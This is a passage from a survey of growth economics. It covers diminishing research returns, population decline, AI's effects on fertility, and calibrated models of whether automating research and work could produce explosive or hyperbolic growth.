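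They also leave out capital, as they acknowledge, so an economy in their models cannot respond to a shortage of researchers by building more machines. They set aside machines able to do all human work as science fiction, and note that no AI had yet made a fundamental contribution to theory, which was true in January 2024 but no longer is. They accept that growth would explode if machines did all the work, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue. Their models are therefore good evidence that AI assistants alone may not be enough, but weak evidence about AI that replaces researchers.

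The model with two kinds of technology may also be too optimistic in assuming that doubling AI technology speeds up general research as much as doubling the number of researchers would. Almeida and colleagues cite a study of bioscience in which new digital tools took up more of researchers' time, because somebody had to check data and supervise laboratory robots.

### A deadline for AI

AI can restore growth only if people invent it, and until then research depends on them. At the GovAI webinar, Charles Jones said that the most interesting question raised by combining the two kinds of model is whether the AI revolution will come soon enough to avoid the Empty Planet. He thought this was possible but "by no means obvious", because AI would not increase the number of ideas left to find.

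Philip Trammell, also speaking at GovAI's webinar, noted that the Empty Planet result fails if capital can accumulate and do the research. Perhaps all that matters is reaching the point where AI can take over research. A little more research funding or slightly higher fertility could make a permanent difference if it got the world to that point, even if the population kept shrinking. Rachael Ngai, another economist on the panel, doubted that AI would replace human researchers soon and observed that large numbers of them were working on improving AI itself.

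Robin Hanson tries to estimate the deadline in his January 2024 Overcoming Bias post, *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will grow for about 30 more years and then shrink along with the population. Once the economy is shrinking, its total output from then on is finite, even over an infinite future. Hanson asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce that total.

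Let D be the doubling time of the growing economy and H the halving time of the shrinking one. The growing economy's total output after T years is proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1), and the shrinking one's total over all time is proportional to H. Setting these equal gives

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. Hanson estimates that if women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves every 60 years, and the period of decline produces as much innovation as 43 years at the familiar pace. The 30 years before the decline bring the total to 73 years' worth. With a fertility rate of 1.68 the total is 92 years' worth, and with 1.05 it is 58.

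Hanson thinks cheap human-level AI would be hard to achieve with that amount of innovation, and warns that deliberately slowing AI would make the deadline harder to meet. AI has since advanced enough to make this part of his argument much less convincing. But the estimate of remaining innovation does not depend on it, and would also apply to other solutions, such as artificial wombs or longer lives.

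Jones's model implies a similar limit. With λ = 1, a population shrinking by 1% a year can do only another 100 years' worth of research at today's pace, and one shrinking by 0.5% a year can do 200 years' worth. If inventing AI that can replace researchers takes more research than that, people never invent it. These figures are not directly comparable with Hanson's, which are in years of a growing economy, where each year contains more research than the last.

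The survival condition adds a second deadline, because AI must arrive while technology is still improving fast enough for feedback to outweigh population decline. If β = 0.5 and λ = 1 again, and technology now grows by 1% a year while the population shrinks by 0.25%, growth without AI falls below the 0.5% threshold after 115 years. Fully automating research before then leads to a singularity, but doing so later only raises technology's ceiling, unless automation also gives growth an immediate boost.

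AI that gives such a boost can arrive much later and still cause a singularity. If the population shrinks by 1% a year and AI multiplies the growth rate by ten as soon as it arrives, the deadline is 130 years from now, when the population will have fallen by 73%. This second deadline disappears if AI can take over production as well as research, because a small population can own an economy of machines that grows by itself.

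Hanson is more pessimistic about what happens once decline begins. In Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that a shrinking economy loses economies of scale and patches up old systems it can no longer afford to replace. He expects that solutions not found before the decline will probably never be found. In Jones's model, by contrast, half of all remaining research takes place after the population has halved. Jones leaves out the economies of scale that Hanson worries about, but Hanson doesn't estimate their size. A sudden end to innovation is therefore much less certain than a gradual slowdown.

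### Could AI raise birth rates?

AI could also change the rate at which the population shrinks. Economic models of fertility treat children as something parents want but that costs them time and money. Miyake (2025), in *Algorithm Impact on Fertility and R&D Sector*, derives a simple version of this choice:

b = m C / (E + qW)

Here b is the number of children, m measures how much parents want them, and C is the parents' consumption. Each child costs education spending E plus the wages lost looking after it, where q is the share of a parent's time a child takes and W is the wage.

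AI can affect every term in this equation except perhaps m. Higher wages let parents afford more, but they also raise the income parents lose by staying at home. If education spending is small and consumption rises in proportion to wages, these two effects cancel. Higher income from capital has no such offset. If AI doubles machine owners' consumption by raising their income from the machines, and wages stay the same, the equation gives those owners, but no one else, twice as many children.

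Miyake concentrates on q, the time that each child takes. If AI halves q and education spending is small, the number of children again doubles. Ngai's remarks suggest why time matters. Family farms once let women combine work with raising children, whereas modern jobs mostly take them away from home. Women also still do about three hours of housework and childcare for every hour that men do. Machines that cook, clean and help look after children could reduce that work, but parents may use the free time to give each child more attention or to do something else.

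Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in *Fertility choices, Demographics and Automation*, model how robots affect wages, and therefore the labour income that parents lose by raising children. In their simulation, a 10% rise in robot productivity increases fertility by about 3.4% if children have no fixed costs. If fertility kept responding at that rate, robots would have to become about twice as productive to raise American fertility from its 2023 level of 1.62 to 2.1. Robots have improved a great deal in recent decades while fertility in rich countries has fallen, so either the effect is smaller or other forces have outweighed it. In a later paper with Naudé, Almeida and Sequeira add that fertility can also fall if automation makes human work much more expensive relative to machine work.

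Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy with AI capital and saving for retirement, in which each child takes up about a fifth of working time. Better AI raises fertility slightly because households become richer, while longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. The result for AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which Yango sets at two. If the elasticity is above about three, AI lowers wages, and in Yango's simulations fertility also falls.

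Yango considers an elasticity above three implausible, since most estimates for capital and labour are below about 1.3. But those estimates come from machines that could do only some of what people do, and AI that could do everything would be a far closer substitute. Machines can sustain growth without people at any elasticity above one, so between one and three they could do so while raising wages and fertility. Yango's simulated improvements in AI are also temporary, and in the baseline each generation is twice as large as the last. The model is therefore little guide to what permanent automation would do to a shrinking population.

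Automation can also affect growth through saving. In overlapping-generations models, young people save part of their wages, and these savings pay for the next generation's capital. If robots lower wages, they can reduce both saving and the number of children families can afford. Watanabe (2023), in *Robot tax and endogenous fertility in an Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that a tax on robots raises both fertility and income per person in the long run. More automation does not always make people richer in this model, unlike in Sasaki's, so who receives the income from machines affects both growth and births.

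Costanzo (2022), in *Robots, Jobs, and Optimal Fertility Timing*, finds that in European regions, greater exposure to industrial robots goes with earlier births in low-skilled and high-skilled labour markets, but later births in medium-skilled ones, where robots tend to reduce demand for workers. These results concern when people have children, not necessarily how many, and they come from robots that replace only some workers. A society in which most people no longer need to work could be very different. Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, can imagine new entertainments driving fertility even lower, or large families becoming the centre of life, and says he has no idea which is more likely.

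Even if AI raised fertility, that alone could not restore hyperbolic growth. The old feedback loop requires population growth to keep rising as technology improves, and there is a limit to how many children people can have. At seven children per woman and 30 years per generation, the population would grow by about 4.2% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this would sustain exponential growth in technology of 1.4% a year. Children would also take more than 20 years to become researchers.

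A smaller rise in fertility could still help AI restore hyperbolic growth by slowing population decline while research or production depends on people. On Hanson's figures, raising fertility from 1.48 to 1.68 children per woman cuts the rate of decline from about 1.2% to 0.6% a year. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, technology would then need to be improving by only 1.2% a year, instead of 2.3%, for automated research to lead to a singularity.

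## Estimates of how fast research returns diminish

How much automated research can help a shrinking population depends mostly on λ and β. Economists can't observe either directly, so they infer them from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research behind it grew.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If λ = 1, the ideas production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so β depends on how far productivity has fallen compared with how far technology has risen. When technology grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, and the calculation becomes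 a simple division:

β/λ = g_R / g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of the number of researchers.

By Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues find that keeping up this pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives 0.19, so with λ = 1, β is about 0.2 and λ/β is about 5. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold, so each 1% improvement made the next one only slightly harder.

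For the whole economy, the usual measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate from the same data that American TFP grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while the number of researchers grew by 5.15%. Over the whole period, the number of researchers rose about 30-fold and TFP only 2.5-fold. Dividing the growth rate of researchers by that of TFP gives a β of 3.7. Bloom and colleagues' calculation, which does not assume steady growth, gives 3.1, or a λ/β of about 1/3.

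Both growth rates are hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, although a graduate in 1949 was a very different worker from one in 2015. Estimates of TFP depend on which inputs economists count and whose output figures they use. For China after 1978, estimated TFP growth is 3.6% a year in one study and roughly zero in another.

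It can also be unclear whose research to count. Bloom and colleagues gave up on using the price of light because they did not know how to add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all made light cheaper. The chip estimate has the same weakness, because it leaves out any contribution from progress in other industries.

### Software

Chess programs provide better data than the economy does. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of tests per day, and output by how much less computing newer versions need to play equally well. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives a λ/β of 2.4. When they instead fit the full ideas production function, allowing for random shocks and sudden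 jumps, they get λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, a ratio of 0.83.

Dividing the growth rates wrongly attributes all of Stockfish's progress to the growth in testing, because Stockfish would have improved even with a constant number of tests. The error fades over a long enough period, but the Stockfish data cover only about a decade. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, so it does not rule out a ratio of one, at which the progress of self-improving software would no longer slow.

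For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average doubling time and a count of the people publishing on the subject. They started from a very broad range of possible values and calculated how much these data narrowed it.

| Software | Efficiency doubles every | λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning to play Atari games | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
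| Solving logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The highest value in the table has a particularly weak basis. Erdil and colleagues got its doubling time by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from what researchers choose to count. For a chess engine, the research input could be the people working on the best engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster, which makes the returns look worse. The measured gain in efficiency also depends on problem size, because a new algorithm may save far more computing on large problems than on small ones.

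Measures of efficiency also leave out the ability to do things no earlier program could. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, cites an estimate for AI software that Davidson and Houlden adjusted upward for new abilities and downward for limits on computing for experiments. The estimated ratio is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The ε of 0.39 that Chan, Winter and colleagues took from past software progress also implies a ratio above one. Forethought puts the chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating at about 50%, which seems reasonable given such wide ranges.

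### Other reasons for falling research productivity

The estimate of 1/3 for the whole economy assumes that research productivity fell because ideas got harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability as the research workforce grew. They estimate this effect using a model in which workers choose between research and other jobs, and data on earnings in each. Effective research input, which is the number of researchers times their average ability, has therefore grown more slowly than the number of researchers.

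This correction raises λ/β from about 1/3 to the 3/5 that Trammell and Korinek cite. For the ratio to rise that much, effective research input must have grown only five ninths as fast as the number of researchers. If that number grew by 5.15% a year, average ability must have fallen by about 2.3% a year, enough to halve it every 30 years.

That is a very steep fall, but some independent evidence supports it. In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare young Americans surveyed from 1979 with a later group surveyed from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group scored lower on an aptitude test, but other workers did not. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also collected roughly 40% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the patent data cannot fully separate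 ability from experience. If inventors now need longer to learn what is already known, their early patents would look worse even if they were just as able.

Average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising, so the effect is temporary. Long-run growth is still λn/β, but λ/β is higher. In Jones's model of a population that shrinks by 1% a year, with technology initially growing at 1%, the higher ratio raises the ceiling on living standards from 1.6 to 1.8 times today's level. The ratio is also close to 2/3, above which fully automated research produces hyperbolic growth if production is Cobb-Douglas, α is 1/3 and the population is constant.

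Some economists find that ideas are barely getting harder to find. Almeida and colleagues describe two such studies, which in this notation put β at or near zero. Ang and Madsen (2015) estimate a β of 0.02 from data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010. Klüppel and Knott (2023) measure research productivity more directly and get values between −0.02 and −0.24, which would mean that ideas are getting slightly easier to find.

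If β is zero and machines do all the research, any positive λ would produce hyperbolic growth. But Ang and Madsen's low β comes from the rival school of growth theory, in which a larger population spreads its researchers over more products, and extra AI researchers might spread out in the same way. The same theory gives more reason for hope about a shrinking population, because if the number of products falls in step with the number of people, research effort per product stays constant and technology keeps improving.

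Klüppel and Knott have to explain why American growth did not accelerate as the number of researchers rose 30-fold. Even at λ = 0.4, that increase would have almost quadrupled the growth rate if β were zero. They find that researchers duplicate each other's work, and suggest that firms have become worse at organising research and outsource too much of it to universities. Almeida and colleagues cite an estimate that badly allocated research has kept annual US growth 0.68 percentage points lower since the 2000s. That effect is large, but far too small to offset a quadrupling. A positive β therefore remains the more likely explanation, although these studies are a good reason to doubt that it is as high as 3.

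### The ratio and its parts

If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, economists can learn from the data only that λg_R equals βg_A. The values λ = 1 and β = 3 then fit exactly as well as λ = 0.25 and β = 0.75. To tell them apart, economists need periods when research effort sped up or slowed down independently of technology. In the American data, research effort and technology have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose.

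When they estimate both parameters, they get a λ of 1.3 and a β of 5.4, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. They cannot reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the growing number of researchers did nothing for American productivity. If λ is positive, the estimated ratio of λ to β is fairly precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. There are good reasons outside these data to believe that research drives growth, but the data alone do not establish it.

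The ratio alone is enough to answer many questions. It determines the long-run growth rate and whether λ − β is positive. It also determines how fast technology must be improving for fully automated research to overcome population decline, because the threshold λη/ε from the survival condition equals η/(1 − β/λ).

But AI could multiply research effort suddenly, and then the separate values matter a great deal. Suppose research effort has been growing by 3% a year and technology by 1%, and research effort then jumps a hundredfold before resuming its 3% growth. The table shows technology as a multiple of what it would have been without the jump.

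| λ and β | Growth rate just after the jump | After 10 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 10% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

The past and distant future are the same in all three rows. In the first row, AI changes the world within a decade, but in the last, people might argue for years about whether it has had any effect.

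The separate values of the two parameters also affect how far living standards could rise without AI. If the population shrinks by 1% a year and technology initially grows by 1% a year, living standards in Jones's model level off at 1.6 times today's level with the first row's values, 2.5 times with the second row's and 6.3 times with the last row's. Low values of both parameters make AI's effect slower and the Empty Planet result less severe.

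The little direct evidence on λ suggests a value below one. The Stockfish estimate is 0.39. Erdil and colleagues also cite two reviews in which Neves and Sequeira examine published estimates and find fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, but only weak diminishing returns to the stock of ideas.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even a well-measured λ might not apply to a hundredfold jump in research effort. A constant λ means that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many researchers there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. In Trammell's account, existing tools and methods limit how much research effort is useful, and adding researchers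 beyond that limit achieves nothing until better methods raise it.

In AI research, more chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires faster chips. Researchers also have to divide the work and learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI system can do this more easily than people, but they tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

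Growth after full automation depends on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models are right. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot keep it rising forever.

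Trammell thinks past growth data contain little information about this ceiling because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Historical estimates are therefore more useful for ruling out an explosion than for predicting one. In Trammell's model too, software that improves itself on a fixed stock of computers will not produce an explosion if AI algorithms have improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown. If they have improved faster, whether an explosion occurs still depends on the ceiling. Trammell nevertheless thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, and that the evidence is weakest on its timing.

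### How easily machines replace workers

The models also need the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Economists estimate it from how firms, industries or countries change their mix of machines and workers when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of one. After correcting for publication bias and weaknesses in common methods, they get 0.3.

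Publication bias explains at least half of the difference. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers tend to discard negative estimates, but they keep estimates that are too high by the same amount. This raises the average published estimate.

The correction greatly changes the models' results. If machines and people have equal weight in production, multiplying the number of machines by a thousand raises output 17-fold when the elasticity of substitution is 0.9, but by only 35% when it is 0.3. At the lower value, a shrinking workforce would limit output almost regardless of how many machines an economy built.

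These estimates are useful for assessing partial automation but of little use for assessing AI that could do every job. An elasticity well below one is a reason to doubt results that depend on Cobb-Douglas production, such as a singularity occurring while people still do a substantial part of the work.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Estimates of β from human research are more likely to apply to AI than estimates of λ, because the easy discoveries are gone for machines too. λ partly reflects how people work together, which is where AI researchers would differ most from human ones. λ also matters most just after a sudden jump in research effort, so human data are least reliable for predicting the first years of automated research.

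Another source of error is that researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments over the period the software estimates cover, so counting only people overstates their contribution to progress. Forethought makes a correction of this kind for chips, where λ/β falls from about 5 to 3 if human thought accounts for 60% of the inputs to research. The same correction would reduce the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to 0.84, which is below the threshold for acceleration. Nobody knows whether 60% is the right figure for software, but even a modest adjustment can reverse the conclusion there, though not for chips.

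Other differences favour AI. Better AI software can produce more capable researchers as well as more of them, whereas human researchers have stayed about equally intelligent as technology advanced. Forethought thinks this could roughly double the value for chips, from 3 to 6, but lowers the figure to 4 because it expects the remaining improvements to be harder to find. These adjustments are informed guesses, as large as the differences between many of the estimates.

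Experiments with AI agents as researchers could replace some of the guesswork. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each team makes in a fixed time. Because every team would start from the same point, differences in their progress would reflect the returns to parallel research rather than the problem getting harder. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far they can raise the limit on what larger teams achieve in that time.

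## Calibrated simulations of AI-driven growth

In 2026, two teams of economists put estimates like these into complete models of an economy with AI and got very different results. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a modest share of work could make growth hyperbolic, and one of their simulations reaches a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that growth accelerates slowly. In their model, even if every machine improved as fast as computers have, income would not become infinite until almost 2060.

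### Four feedback loops in one condition

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, AI does part of the work in four sectors. One makes goods and services, and the others do research on AI software, on chips and on all other technology. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the economy buys, how much computing each chip does, and how much work the software gets out of that computing. Growth is hyperbolic if

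f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over in goods production (Y), software research (S), chip or hardware research (H) and other research (A). Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in that field, with λ equal to one.

The left side is the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises in response to an initial 1% increase in AI labour. If it is more than 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the last.

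In software, 1% more AI labour raises research input by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S% more efficient, so the same chips do that much more work. The chip term works in the same way. In goods production, the extra AI labour first raises output by (1−α)f_Y%. Investing some of this output in ordinary capital raises output further, until the total gain is f_Y%. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, it then buys f_Y% more of them. In other research, the extra AI labour improves general technology by f_A/β_A%. Capital accumulation multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α), and the economy spends some of the extra output on more chips.

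The β values come from estimates of past research returns. The table uses 0.2 for chips, 1 for software and 3 for other technology, with α = 1/3.

| Where AI does the work | Term | Contribution if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | f_Y | 1 |
| Software research | f_S/1 | 1 |
| Chip research | f_H/0.2 | 5 |
| Other research | f_A/(2/3 × 3) | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes hyperbolic once that share passes 1/7.5, or 13%. If AI works only in software and chip research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%, and if it works only in chip research, 1/5, or 20%. Automating a chip research task contributes five times as much to explosive growth as automating a production task, and ten times as much as automating a task in other research. Automating all of software research and nothing else only just reaches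 the threshold.

Growth would speed up well before the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

These thresholds depend heavily on the contribution from chips. If human thought accounts for only 60% of the inputs to chip research, as in Forethought's correction, that contribution falls from 5 to 3. The thresholds then rise to 18% for all sectors, 25% for software and chips, and 33% for chips alone. These are still small shares of all human work, so the finding holds even with a fairly large error in this estimate.

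This result is less likely to hold under a different assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the share of income going to a given set of tasks stays the same however cheap those tasks become. If AI does 13% of the work that people used to do, its owners receive 13% of what was labour income, or about 9% of total output. This share stays the same even if AI labour becomes a million times more plentiful, and each doubling of AI labour raises output by the same percentage.

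### A singularity in six years

In their simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in the other sectors. The left side of the condition is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 1.3, which is slightly above the threshold.

A value this close to one is compatible with a singularity many decades away. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years because AI is already improving quickly. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. In a hyperbolic equation, doubling the initial growth rate halves the time to the singularity, so a loop that starts at these speeds can reach it quickly even if each round of improvement is only slightly larger than the last.

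The simulated singularity also requires AI to take over some work outside software. Without the extra 5%, the left side would be exactly one with these values, so feedback would sustain growth without accelerating it. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the left side would be 0.99 even with the extra 5%, and there would be no singularity. The two values of β correspond to a λ/β of 0.67 and 1 respectively, and estimates for software are too imprecise to distinguish between them.

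Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year run as a back-of-the-envelope illustration that leaves out bottlenecks. It is weak evidence about when a singularity would happen, but it does give good reason to think that one does not require AI to do most of the world's work if production is Cobb-Douglas.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Charles Jones, who derived the Empty Planet result, and Christopher Tonetti build their model around the bottlenecks that the six-year run leaves out. Jones often illustrates these bottlenecks, or weak links, with the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986 even though its other parts worked.

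In their model, production requires many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one. The tasks are gross complements, as in the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. They add separate productivity levels for machines and people at each task, and these levels change over time. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

Suppose that some tasks now account for a share v of output, and that machines become infinitely good at them while everything else stays the same. With ω (omega) for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

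(1/(1−v))^(ω/(1−ω))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. At an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2% richer, the figure Jones uses in his talks. At 0.3, the value in the main simulations, the gain is less than 1%. The economy would no longer spend anything on software, but it would still need just as much food, transport and medical care, and the people and machines that provide them.

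Jones and Tonetti consider a much larger change. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of output and that machines become infinitely productive at all of it. Under the same formula, output rises surprisingly little when the elasticity is low, by less than 20% at 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. It more than triples at 0.75 and becomes infinite at 1.

The 2% figure is consistent with the six-year simulation because it covers only the value of doing today's software tasks infinitely well, with no change in which tasks software can do. Davidson and colleagues consider software that does research and takes over other work. Software that could drive trucks or design medicines could be worth far more than 2% of output. In the Jones and Tonetti model, too, nearly all the long-run gains come from automating more tasks.

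The best evidence for a low elasticity may be the trend in spending on computers. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Over this period, computers became vastly cheaper and took over many new tasks. With Cobb-Douglas production, taking over more tasks should have raised their share. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones on the same puzzle, that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

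The computer figures come from statistics published in 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI, and they describe machines that could do only certain kinds of work. But they suggest that an enormous fall in the price of computing is not enough to make growth explode, so anyone who uses a model to predict an explosion has to explain why the next such fall would cause one.

### How much past growth came from automation

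Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They needed to know what share of tasks machines did at each date, which no statistical agency measures, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that were essential throughout the period and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one.

On these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

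They can then work out how fast machines and people improved. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the others, and at an elasticity of 0.3 this accounts for 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4% a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at the tasks they still do and for other sources of productivity growth. The official figures already exclude the effect of better schooling. Nearly all of the 1.2% yearly growth in total factor productivity must therefore have come from machines, which improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

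How much of this growth to credit to automation depends on the definition. When a firm switches from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker does not. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. They find that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks while the other two thirds limited growth.

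The 87% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. At an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, which implies that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the argument that machines were responsible for most growth no longer holds. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 seminar, reports that an earlier version of the paper put automation's contribution at around half. With gross complements, improving the same machines forever brings smaller and smaller gains, and this general point is more robust than any of the figures.

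### Slow and fast versions of the future

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, so automation that raises output also speeds up the search for ideas, which they call a flywheel.

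The simulations use two sets of parameters. In the slow version, AI continues the pattern of automation in the private business sector. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve at the pace of the computer industry.

| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year at first | 1.7% | 4% |
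| Initial growth in income per person | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | No sign of it this century | Before 2060 |

Each version has three possible endings: machines can eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share approaches zero without ever reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow version, however, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so people living through those years could not tell from growth statistics whether an explosion was coming. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher in this version than if growth had stayed at 2%.

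The figures above come from the March 2026 draft of the paper, which is labelled preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, reports that a newer draft lowers the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.2 but has growth of 13% in 2040 in the fast version. Lowering the elasticity alone should slow growth, so the revision must have changed other parameters by enough to outweigh it. The long delay before growth takes off in the slow version has remained through the revisions, but the growth rate in any particular year of the fast version is little more than an illustration.

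In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives another reason to take the slower possibilities seriously. He suggests that electricity, engines and computers may only have stopped American growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find. AI could likewise do no more than keep growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this the pessimistic view. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

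### Putting a shrinking population into the models

Neither simulation includes a falling population. Davidson and colleagues' theorem assumes that labour and other inputs from outside the feedback loops do not shrink. Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1% a year, faster than world population is growing now.

In the slow version, this assumption turns out to matter more than almost anything else. Let Γ (gamma) be the percentage by which income per person eventually rises if research spending rises by 1%. Jones and Tonetti calculate a value of 0.95 for the slow version and 2.06 for the fast one. Research spending grows with total output, at n + g, where n is population growth and g is growth in income per person. Ideas getting harder to find pulls the other way, at a rate of g/Γ. Once the economy's mix of machines and labour has settled down, the growth rate g therefore changes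 each year by a proportion

n + g − g/Γ

If Γ is below one, g is smaller than g/Γ, so growth can accelerate only if n is positive. With n = 1% and Γ = 0.95, growth in income per person approaches 19% a year extremely slowly. If the population is constant, growth slows towards zero, and if the population shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling.

The table applies this equation to different rates of population growth, starting from 2% growth in the slow version and 4.2% in the fast one.

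| Population growth per year | Slow version: growth after 50 years | Fast version: years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 38 |
| 0% | 1.9% | 46 |
| −0.5% | 1.5% | 53 |
| −1% | 1.2% | 62 |

The equation simplifies the full model. In the fast version, it gives almost exactly the same date for the singularity, but in the slow version, it makes growth accelerate faster than in the full simulation. The slow column is therefore more reliable for the direction of changes than for their size.

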